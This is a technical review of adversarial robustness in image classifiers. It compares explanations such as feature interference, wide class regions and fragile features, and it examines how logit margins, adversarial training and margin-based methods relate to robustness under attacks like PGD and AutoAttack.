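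In two dimensions, one can estimate the correlation for an attack that ignored interference. Ten class vectors of equal length, evenly spaced around a circle, have an average absolute cosine of 0.61, the value in the table. For this arrangement, the correlation over all ten classes equals the cosine of the angle between w_t − w_s and Jδ. That angle must be less than 90 degrees for the perturbation to raise t relative to s. If Jδ points in a random direction that meets this condition, the average correlation is 2/π, or about 0.64. Leaving out s and t changes this average to between 0.58 and 0.69, depending on how far apart they are.

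The measured 0.89 should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero. It is well above the baseline, so the features move more directly towards the target than chance would suggest. The baseline also falls as dimensions are added, to 0.50 with three dimensions and 0.38 with five, if the class vectors are spread evenly in all directions and every class is counted. Part of the downward trend in the table therefore also follows from the algebra.

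#### Fragility without interference

At ten dimensions the average absolute cosine is 0.12, close to the absolute cosine of 1/9 in the simplex that ten classes form in neural collapse. In a perfect simplex, every other class vector has the same dot product with w_t as with w_s, so r_c is zero for those classes. Moving straight from s to t then leaves their logits unchanged, and there is almost no pattern for an attack to follow. A correlation as weak as 0.16 is expected with this geometry.

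The network is just as fragile with ten dimensions as with two, however. The overlap between class vectors falls by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, about 20% are still classified correctly after it with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out a general loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images falls along with clean accuracy as the bottleneck tightens, while accuracy under attack hardly changes. That argument is reasonable, but the same figures provide no evidence that interference between class vectors determines how fragile these networks are. A smaller attack budget might reveal a difference, since the current attack succeeds on most images in every network.

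In Stevinson and colleagues' experiment without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of feature dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. This conclusion has a similar gap, because the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, and a network can have a highly patterned response to attacks without being easier to fool.

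The remaining fragility must come largely from J. To first order, a perturbation δ closes the gap between s and t by (w_t − w_s)·Jδ. If the class vectors barely interfere and a change of 2/255 per colour value still closes the gap, the layers before the bottleneck must be amplifying that change. Interference between unlabelled features in those layers could be responsible, but we cannot tell from the class vectors. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and they expect interference to dominate mainly where capacity is scarce.

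### The size of class regions

The second explanation considers only which images the network assigns to each class, not its internal features. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study what they call a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class more than 90% probability. Most of these images look nothing like the class to a person.

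To sample the region for "cat", they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that increases the cat probability, and stop as soon as it passes 90%. They then measure how widely the resulting images are spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. If all 3,072 variances of a CIFAR-10 image are equal, the ratio is 3,072. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2.

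For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's regions and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

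CLIP gave similar results. The region contained all images with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom", and its ratio exceeded 135,000. A string of random letters gave about the same ratio as the meaningful descriptions. Photographs usually reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple description of their content, so the 0.6 threshold is very strict, and the comparison is with a region that excludes most real photographs.

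These figures depend on how the samples were made. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the samples for the standard network barely differ from that. The result shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it does not measure the dimension of the whole region in the strict sense. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so an image with more than 90% probability has a small neighbourhood of images that also exceed 90%. Every such region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network, although how widely the samples spread varies.

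#### The distance argument

Salvatore and colleagues argue that if a class region extends in nearly every direction, any image must be close to it. They make this precise for a toy region, an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre, placed in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, so each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance within the directions that it does have.

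For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. In the simulation, it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The second term shows that this drop also requires large radii. With d = D and a tiny R, the formula gives D/6, or 512, the same as for a single point.

Even the smaller figure, a squared distance of 50, is too large to explain adversarial examples. It corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. The toy calculation supports the direction of the argument, but the distances in real networks have to be measured.

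#### The test across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them defended models from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had smaller participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their regions were also further from random noise. The squared distance rose from close to zero for the widest regions to about 600 for the narrowest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. A set of ImageNet models showed the same trends.

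The distance result is almost a restatement of robustness. The distance from a photograph of a dog to the "cat" region is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network classify the photograph as "cat" with 90% confidence, so robust networks should have larger distances under any theory. The participation ratio is therefore more informative than the distance.

Narrower regions and robustness may both result from lower sensitivity to the input, so a correlation between them across networks cannot show that narrower regions cause robustness. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, which raises robust accuracy. The lower sensitivity also means that an image of noise has to change much more before the network becomes confident, and larger, more structured changes would lower the participation ratio.

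The fixed threshold is also a problem, because doubling a network's logits enlarges every region defined by 90% probability without changing the network's predictions or robust accuracy. With two classes, the required logit lead falls from 2.2 to 1.1 on the original scale. Robust networks typically give correctly classified images only 60 to 70% confidence, compared with 95% or more for standard networks, so the same threshold is much harder for them to reach. Repeating the measurements with a threshold adjusted to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

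A network can evidently gain considerable robustness while some of its class regions stay almost as wide as a standard network's. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from its regions still looked like noise. Recognisable images appeared only in the narrowest regions of the most robust networks, such as a deer from a region with a ratio of 80.

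### Fragile patterns and how to tell the explanations apart

In an older account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that strongly predict the label but that small perturbations can easily reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy favors using them.

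Their best-known evidence comes from training on images that seem mislabelled. They perturb a photograph of a dog until a network predicts "cat", label the result "cat", and train a new network on many such images. The new network still classifies unaltered photographs well, so the perturbations must contain something that helps identify cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats this result. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could produce the same outcome if a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that overlap with the target. The experiment is hard to reconcile with perturbations being meaningless noise, but it does not decide between these two accounts.

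Changing one suspected cause at a time would be more decisive.

| Change | If interference is the cause | If wide class regions are the cause | If fragile patterns are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the features more dimensions, with the same data | Fragility falls | Fragility falls only if the regions shrink | Little change |
| Train the network to be unsure about noise images | Little change | Fragility falls | Little change |
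| Remove fragile patterns from the training images | Fragility falls only if interference does | Fragility falls only if the regions shrink | Fragility falls |

The first test supports interference in the toy classifier but not in the vision transformers, where widening the last layer barely helped. A full test would have to widen the earlier layers too. The second test needs no adversarial training, so it would separate the effect of region width from the effect of the lower sensitivity that adversarial training produces. For the third test, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that ordinary training on a dataset with only robust patterns gave a network some robustness. This result supports the fragile-pattern account, although a network with fewer patterns to represent might also have less interference.

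Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes such a link. He trained networks to compress and reconstruct 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the networks represented exactly the 30 strong features, and superposition fell because the fragile features were gone. The design makes this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and perturbations could be up to a tenth of the average input's length. With each feature present in a fifth of the inputs, that limit is about 1.3, over six times the largest value a weak feature could take. The experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, but not that they do so in an image classifier.

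The causes may also differ from one perturbation to another. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes perturbations that add or remove predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which cross a decision boundary without using such patterns. Training new networks on each kind separately, with the attacker's target as the label, could help tell the two kinds apart. A network should learn something about ordinary images from perturbations that use predictive patterns, but little or nothing from bugs.

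## How adversarial training changes margins and sensitivity

Adversarially trained networks usually have smaller logit margins than ordinary ones, even though they resist attacks better. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They explained it with an estimate that treats a deep network as linear near each image.

### The margin divided by the gradient gap

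A small perturbation δ changes the logit z_c by about ∇z_c·δ, where ∇z_c is the logit's gradient with respect to the image. The true class's lead over class j therefore changes by about (∇z_y − ∇z_j)·δ. In a linear classifier the difference between the gradients is w_y − w_j, and the earlier result for an ℓ∞ budget carries over: the worst perturbation of size ε reduces the lead by ε‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁. Class j draws level when this equals the original lead, so the smallest successful perturbation has a size of about

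ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The denominator here is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient gap. The smallest ratio over all rival classes is an estimate of the input margin.

The following invented numbers show how a network can become more robust while its margin falls.

| Network | Logit margin | Gradient gap | Estimated smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01, or 2.55/255 |
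| Adversarially trained | 5 | 100 | 0.05, or 12.75/255 |

The adversarially trained network has half the margin of the ordinary network but only a tenth of the gradient gap, so an attacker needs a perturbation five times as large to fool it. An attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 should fool the ordinary network but not the adversarially trained one. Like the Lipschitz bound, the ratio of margin to gradient gap does not depend on the scale of the logits, so it is a fairer way to compare networks than the margin alone.

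Training can raise the ratio by increasing the margin, by shrinking the gradients, or by aligning the gradients so that an input change that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the others. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training raises it mainly by shrinking the gradients and slightly by aligning them better. The margins also shrank, but far less than the gradients.

They attribute the smaller margins to the cross-entropy loss. An adversarially trained network still misclassifies many of the perturbed images it trains on, and confident mistakes incur a high loss, so training with this loss leads to smaller logits. The same effect gives the logits a finite best scale as soon as a data set contains one error. Training against stronger attacks shrank the logits further, but the overall shrinkage was too small to account for all of the fall in the margins.

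### Where the linear estimate fails

Shafahi and colleagues predicted robust accuracy by counting the images whose estimated smallest adversarial perturbation was larger than the budget. They compared this prediction with the accuracy under an attack on the difference between logits.

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 10.64% |
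| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.41% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula closely predicts accuracy under a one-step attack but overestimates how robust the network is. The network's accuracy was 55.57% under FGSM, which takes one step and so relies on the same linear approximation as the formula. PGD with 20 steps reduced the accuracy to 46.90%, eight points below the prediction.

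On MNIST the formula instead underestimates accuracy. It predicts 56.73% for the adversarially trained network, which had an accuracy of 93.9% even against 40 steps of PGD. The budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, so the formula extrapolates from the gradient at the clean image over a much longer distance. The estimate is too low if the lead shrinks more slowly further from the image. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values, so it includes changes an attacker cannot make, such as darkening a black pixel.

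### Comparing networks and comparing images

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango et al., 2021) examined the margins of ResNet-18 networks more closely. It measured robust accuracy with two AutoAttack attacks, APGD on cross-entropy followed by APGD on DLR.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
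| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between their two highest logits. On CIFAR-10, these gaps were most often close to zero and rarely exceeded five. Yet within a single robust network, attacks were much less likely to change the prediction for images with larger gaps.

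The two findings are compatible because the gradient gap differs so much between the two kinds of network. The invented example above can show this if each network has the same gradient gap for every image. In the ordinary network, images with margins of 10 and 20 have estimated smallest perturbations of 0.01 and 0.02, both below the budget of 0.031. In the robust network, margins of 2 and 5 give 0.02 and 0.05, and only the second exceeds the budget. A larger margin makes an image safer within either network, but a margin of 5 in the robust network protects an image more than a margin of 20 in the ordinary one. Real gradient gaps also vary from image to image, which weakens the relationship between margin and robustness within a network.

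Results from Seguin and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that robustness requires small logit gaps. Late in 200 epochs of adversarial training, the maximum logits and the gaps on training images became large, yet the networks stayed robust. The gaps on test images remained small, but a network that is still uncertain about new images will have small gaps there whether or not they help make it robust.

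Ordinary and robust networks are also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by the network's confidence. An average of 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between an ordinary and a robust network, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

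### The order of the wrong classes

The logits of the wrong classes show which mistakes a network is likely to make. For each true class, Seguin and colleagues averaged the logits over the images that the network classified correctly, then ranked the wrong classes by their average logit. When the network misclassified an image, clean or attacked, it usually chose a class near the top of this ranking. This was true of both standard and robust networks, although the errors of robust networks were spread over slightly more classes.

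To test whether the order matters for robustness, they used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's logits. The student saw only clean images, so any robustness it learned had to come from the teacher's logits. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when they altered those logits before training the student.

| Logits that the student learned from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
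|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Highest logit kept, the rest shuffled, teacher's errors corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in an ordinary teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Keeping the three highest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping seven preserved about 99%. The students in the last row learned from logits with exactly the same sizes and gaps as a robust network's, but assigned to classes in an ordinary network's order. These students had no robustness, so small margins on clean images are not enough to make a network robust.

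In the third row, correcting the labels of the roughly 20% of training images that the teacher misclassified removed the student's remaining robustness. The teacher's mistakes apparently carried information about which classes a robust network tends to confuse. The experiment does not show that the order of the classes itself makes a network robust, because that order may only reflect which visual patterns the teacher uses. In students without robustness, the representations of attacked images were already poor after the first block of layers, long before the network computes the logits.

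### Imitating small margins without attacks

Adversarial training is expensive, so researchers tried to reproduce its effect on the logits directly. They used three main methods:

- **Label smoothing** replaces the one-hot label with a less certain one. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the true class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K.
- **Logit squeezing** adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss.
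- **Logit pairing** penalises differences between the logits of two images, such as a clean image and its attacked version.

Label smoothing gives the margin a finite target, because the loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the smoothed label. With ten classes and α = 0.2, those probabilities are 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others, so the target margin is log 41, or about 3.7. With α = 0.95, the strongest setting that Shafahi and colleagues tried, the target margin is 0.42.

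Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing worked by itself. On MNIST, networks trained with either method had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Label smoothing reduced the gradient gap but also the margin, leaving their ratio slightly worse. Both methods became much more effective when Shafahi and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images. The best MNIST network reached 83.6%, compared with about 12% for noise alone and 93.2% for adversarial training. With noise, logit squeezing increased the margins, so these networks were not harder to attack because of small margins.

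On CIFAR-10 the combination seemed to beat adversarial training. These are results for 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |

In the last row, changing the attack's objective lowered the measured accuracy of the label-smoothed network by 13 points, while that of the adversarially trained network barely changed. The logit-squeezed network lost its lead when the attack used 1,000 steps instead of 20. Its accuracy fell to 40.94%, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks. They still describe the effect of the extra steps as small, which is hard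 to accept for a drop of 11 points.

The CIFAR-100 results show a similar pattern. Increasing the attack from 7 to 200 steps reduced accuracy from 37.08% to 26.00% for a logit-squeezed network, but only from 20.08% to 16.50% for an adversarially trained one. The logit-squeezed network was still more accurate, but the other network had been trained against a weak attack with only two steps. An attack that keeps lowering accuracy as it takes more steps has probably not found the worst perturbation, so 26.00% may also overstate the logit-squeezed network's robustness.

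Other researchers reached less favourable conclusions about the approach. Seguin and colleagues cite several studies in which label smoothing made gradients harder for an attacker to follow and protected against only a few kinds of attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) questioned the robustness of logit pairing, and by extension that of logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues stated their objection in the title of their paper, *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*. If a defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find, they still exist, and a better search can find them.

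### Enlarging the input margin

Another approach, MMA training by Ding and colleagues, pushes the decision boundary away from each training image. It searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then lowers the loss at the perturbed image. That image sits on the boundary, so raising the true class's score there relative to the other classes moves the boundary outwards. The method stops increasing an image's input margin once it exceeds a chosen maximum.

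Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. Ding and colleagues prove that such training increases a lower bound on the input margin when the budget is smaller than the margin. If the budget is larger, it increases only an upper bound. For example, if an image is 2/255 from the decision boundary and the budget is 8/255, training lowers the loss at a point well beyond the boundary, and can do so without moving the boundary.

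One experiment measured the input margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2 perturbations. After adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. Adversarial training had increased the margins of images that were already easy to classify, but had increased them little for many of the hard ones.

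The accuracy figures below come from a combination of 320 PGD runs per image, some of them computed on other networks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial, budget 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, maximum margin 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

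MMA training combined high clean accuracy with reasonable accuracy at both budgets, although TRADES was clearly better at the usual budget. Ding and colleagues noticed that training only on the boundary points made the network's outputs so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the shortest perturbation. They added an ordinary loss on clean images to counteract this. A gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no errors that PGD had missed.

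### Emphasising images near the boundary

Several later methods give more weight to training images that are difficult for the network. GAIRAT gives an image more weight if PGD needs fewer steps to fool the network, and MAIL gives it more weight if the true class has a small lead in probability. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) retrained these methods and MMA under one set-up and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

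| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 23.7% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 23.2% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 24.3% |
| SOVR with TRADES | 49.8% | 53.3% | 24.6% |

Most methods that emphasise difficult images looked better than adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL were about 8 to 11 points worse on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

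Kanai and colleagues compared the logit margins of attacked training images under adversarial training and under weighted methods. With adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, large for easy images and near zero for difficult ones. With the weighted methods, they formed a single group near zero. The weighted methods did not raise the margins of the difficult images, and they lowered those of the easy images by giving those images relatively small weights.

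#### The one-versus-rest loss

SOVR, the alternative that Kanai and colleagues propose, keeps cross-entropy for the easy images but uses a different loss for the difficult ones:

log(1 + e^(−z_y)) + Σ log(1 + e^(z_j)), where the sum runs over all j ≠ y

This one-versus-rest loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. It pushes the true class's logit above zero and every other logit below zero, so it depends on the logits' values as well as the differences between them.

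To see why the one-versus-rest loss produces larger margins than cross-entropy, suppose gradient descent could move the logits of one image freely. Under the one-versus-rest loss, the true logit z_y rises late in training at a rate of about e^(−z_y), so after time t it is close to log t. Each wrong logit falls to about −log t in the same way, so the margin is about 2 log t. Under cross-entropy, the margin m grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m), so it increases only like log t. A larger weight on the cross-entropy loss multiplies t by a constant, which adds a constant to the margin but can't double it. In actual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the one-versus-rest loss increased the margin by a factor of 1.87.

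Robust accuracy rose far less, with SOVR improving on adversarial training by 1.4 points on a ResNet-18. Applying the new loss to every image gave the largest margins but also widened the gap between training and test robustness. The best result came from applying it to the 40% of images with the smallest margins. Kanai and colleagues also used margins and gradient norms to estimate how many images an attack might cause the model to misclassify. This number was lower with SOVR than with adversarial training, so the larger margins did not come only from larger logits.

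Extra training data helped more than the choice of loss. With a million additional images from a generative model, adversarial training of a WideResNet reached 59.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and SOVR reached 60.9%. A larger network had already reached about 64.6% by March 2021. At the smaller perturbation budget used for ImageNet, the defended model from the MALT comparison kept 59.90% accuracy. RobustBench's public ranking also accepts stronger attacks and attacks tailored to a particular defence, so a model's score can fall after its publication.

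#### Choosing which images to attack

The margin can also be used to choose which training images to perturb, which saves computation because the rest are left unperturbed. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to choose them. Its own method, AGAT, applies flips, shifts and similar changes to each image and selects those whose logits change most relative to the change in their pixels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD when training perturbed 20% of each batch.

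| Images perturbed in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.87% | 36.09% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 71.44% | 31.95% |
| 20%, chosen by logit margin | 73.56% | 31.92% |
| 20%, chosen by AGAT | 74.40% | 38.49% |

Selecting images by their logit margin gave no more robustness than selecting them at random. Asante and colleagues argue that the margin describes the network only at the image. They prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a point and arbitrarily steep logits around it. This is true even of linear classifiers. Such a point isn't necessarily easy to attack, because a large enough margin can make up for any steepness. Robustness again depends on the ratio of margin to steepness. AGAT measures only the steepness, and only along one random alteration per image.

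The results also need testing with AutoAttack, which Asante and colleagues did not use, because GAIRAT and MAIL had also looked good under the weaker PGD attack. Their figure for full adversarial training is well below the 48.0% that Kanai and colleagues measured with a similar network, even with a stronger attack, so the baseline was probably far from fully trained.

### Training on the ratio itself

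The ratio of margin to gradient gap estimates the input margin, and Elsayed and colleagues proposed a loss that trains a network to increase this ratio directly. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested this loss on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network and added parts of DyART, a more elaborate method, one at a time.

| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
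|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss on the ratio | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| The same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, with an exponential penalty on small ratios | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack fooled the fourth network on almost every image, even though the network seemed more robust than DyART when tested only with APGD on cross-entropy.

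A likely reason is that the method treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights, because calculating how the gradient gap depends on the weights takes a lot of computation. Each update can then raise the margin, but the loss does not directly reward a smaller gradient gap. Multiplying all the logits by ten would improve this loss while leaving the true ratio unchanged. Larger logits would also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which would explain why one attack failed and the full set succeeded. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD would be a simple way to do so.

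DyART instead searches for the nearest boundary point and calculates how the distance to it depends on the weights. Brooks and colleagues credit its success to this more accurate calculation. The results fit that explanation, but they did not test the simple method with only the calculation corrected. Their conclusion that initial ordinary training and the exponential penalty improve robustness has even less support, because both improvements almost disappear under AutoAttack. Searching for the boundary more accurately did not help by itself, and reached only 5.40% under APGD.

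### Larger margins and random noise

Some methods enlarge margins to protect against noise, blur and bad weather rather than deliberate attacks. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) introduces MaCS, which adds two penalties to cross-entropy. The first applies when the logit margin is below 1 and equals the square of the shortfall. The second grows with the difference between the predictions for a clean image and for a slightly noisy or blurred copy.

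With a ResNet-50, the method raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.92% to 43.48% on CIFAR-10, and from 20.00% to 24.60% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 3.5 and 5.8 points, so much of the gain may come from better classification in general. The training also included noise and blur. In a separate breakdown for CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on weather effects and 1.3 points on digital distortions, neither of which the network had trained on.

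Khazem reports that the average margin on CIFAR-100 rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while the logits' response to random noise fell from 4.87 to 3.52 per unit of noise. The ratio of margin to noise response more than doubled, from 0.47 to 1.03. These numbers need some caution because the paper gives the same two margins for two different architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Even if Khazem's results are correct, they do not measure resistance to attacks, because Khazem averaged the response over random directions. The gradient gap describes the response in the most harmful direction, and the earlier MNIST-sized example showed how much the two can differ.

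## How well the logit margin predicts robustness for a single input

Attacking one image thoroughly can take thousands of runs of the network. The logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, requires only the single run, or forward pass, that produces the prediction. Within an adversarially trained network, images with larger margins tend to be more robust to attacks. If this tendency is strong enough, one can use the margin to flag fragile predictions as they are made and send those images to a person or a slower check.

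### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins rank images in the same order. For any two images x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

where d_in is the input margin and d_out is the logit margin. They use the label-free logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits. Only the order matters, so doubling every logit has no effect on margin consistency.

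An image is fragile at budget ε if its input margin is at most ε. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a logit-margin cutoff can separate fragile from robust images at every budget if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

1. Suppose the network is margin-consistent. In any finite set of images, find the fragile image with the largest input margin, and use its logit margin λ as the cutoff. The other fragile images have input margins no larger than this one, so their logit margins are at most λ. The robust images have larger input margins, so their logit margins are above λ.
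2. Suppose the network ranks two images in opposite orders. The first has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 1, and the second has an input margin of 2/255 and a logit margin of 3. At a budget of 4/255 only the second is fragile, but any cutoff high enough to flag it also flags the first.

Strictly, a cutoff can also work when two images have equal input margins but different logit margins, a case the definition rules out. Such exact ties should hardly ever occur.

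Real networks are only partly margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means the two margins order 87.5% of pairs the same way.

### Evidence from robust networks

The main experiment covered 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 networks trained for robustness, most of them from RobustBench. To estimate input margins, Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack, on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

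The table gives results for perturbations of up to 8/255. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column uses a cutoff that flags 95% of the fragile images.

| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0% to 97.9% | 13% to 33% |
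| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4% to 98.0% | 12% to 30% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |

For 30 of the 32 networks, the logit margin is a good guide to which predictions are fragile, but it also produces false alarms. If half of 1,000 images are fragile and the false-alarm rate is 20%, the cutoff flags 475 of the 500 fragile images and 100 of the 500 robust ones. That is accurate enough to choose which images to examine more closely, but a system that refused to answer on every flagged image would reject many robust ones.

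The relationship also held for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, with τ between 0.66 and 0.80, and for five robust ImageNet networks, with τ between 0.63 and 0.78. Its strength did not depend on how robust the network was. One CIFAR-100 network had a robust accuracy of 19% and a τ of 0.83, while the DyART network had a robust accuracy of 64% and a τ of 0.43.

Evaluating a margin-consistent network's robustness also takes less computation. One can attack a small random sample, choose the logit margin cutoff that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy, and use it to estimate robust accuracy on the remaining images without attacking them. With 300 attacked images, the estimate was on average within 2 percentage points of AutoAttack's result for most networks, but it was inaccurate for the two exceptions.

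### Why the rankings usually agree

A Lipschitz bound cannot explain the agreement. It limits the logit margin to at most a constant times the distance to the boundary, so a large margin guarantees some distance, but a small margin is possible at any distance. For example, if the constant is 1, an image at distance 1 can have a margin of 0.9 while another at distance 2 has a margin of 0.5, so the image with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

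The order can also reverse because sensitivity varies between images. If two images have logit margins of 2 and 3 but gradient gaps of 20 and 60, their estimated distances from the boundary are 0.10 and 0.05, so the image with the larger logit margin is easier to attack.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the feature extractor is a local isometry up to scale, meaning that it multiplies small distances by a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. The nearest boundary point in image space then maps to the nearest boundary point in feature space. If the factor is the same for every image, the feature margin is a fixed multiple of the input margin. The logit margin is also a fixed multiple of the input margin if the class vectors are about equally far apart.

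To test this hypothesis, they measured how far the features move between an image and its closest adversarial example. As predicted, this distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. But a feature extractor that is about equally sensitive near most images could produce the same correlations without being an isometry.

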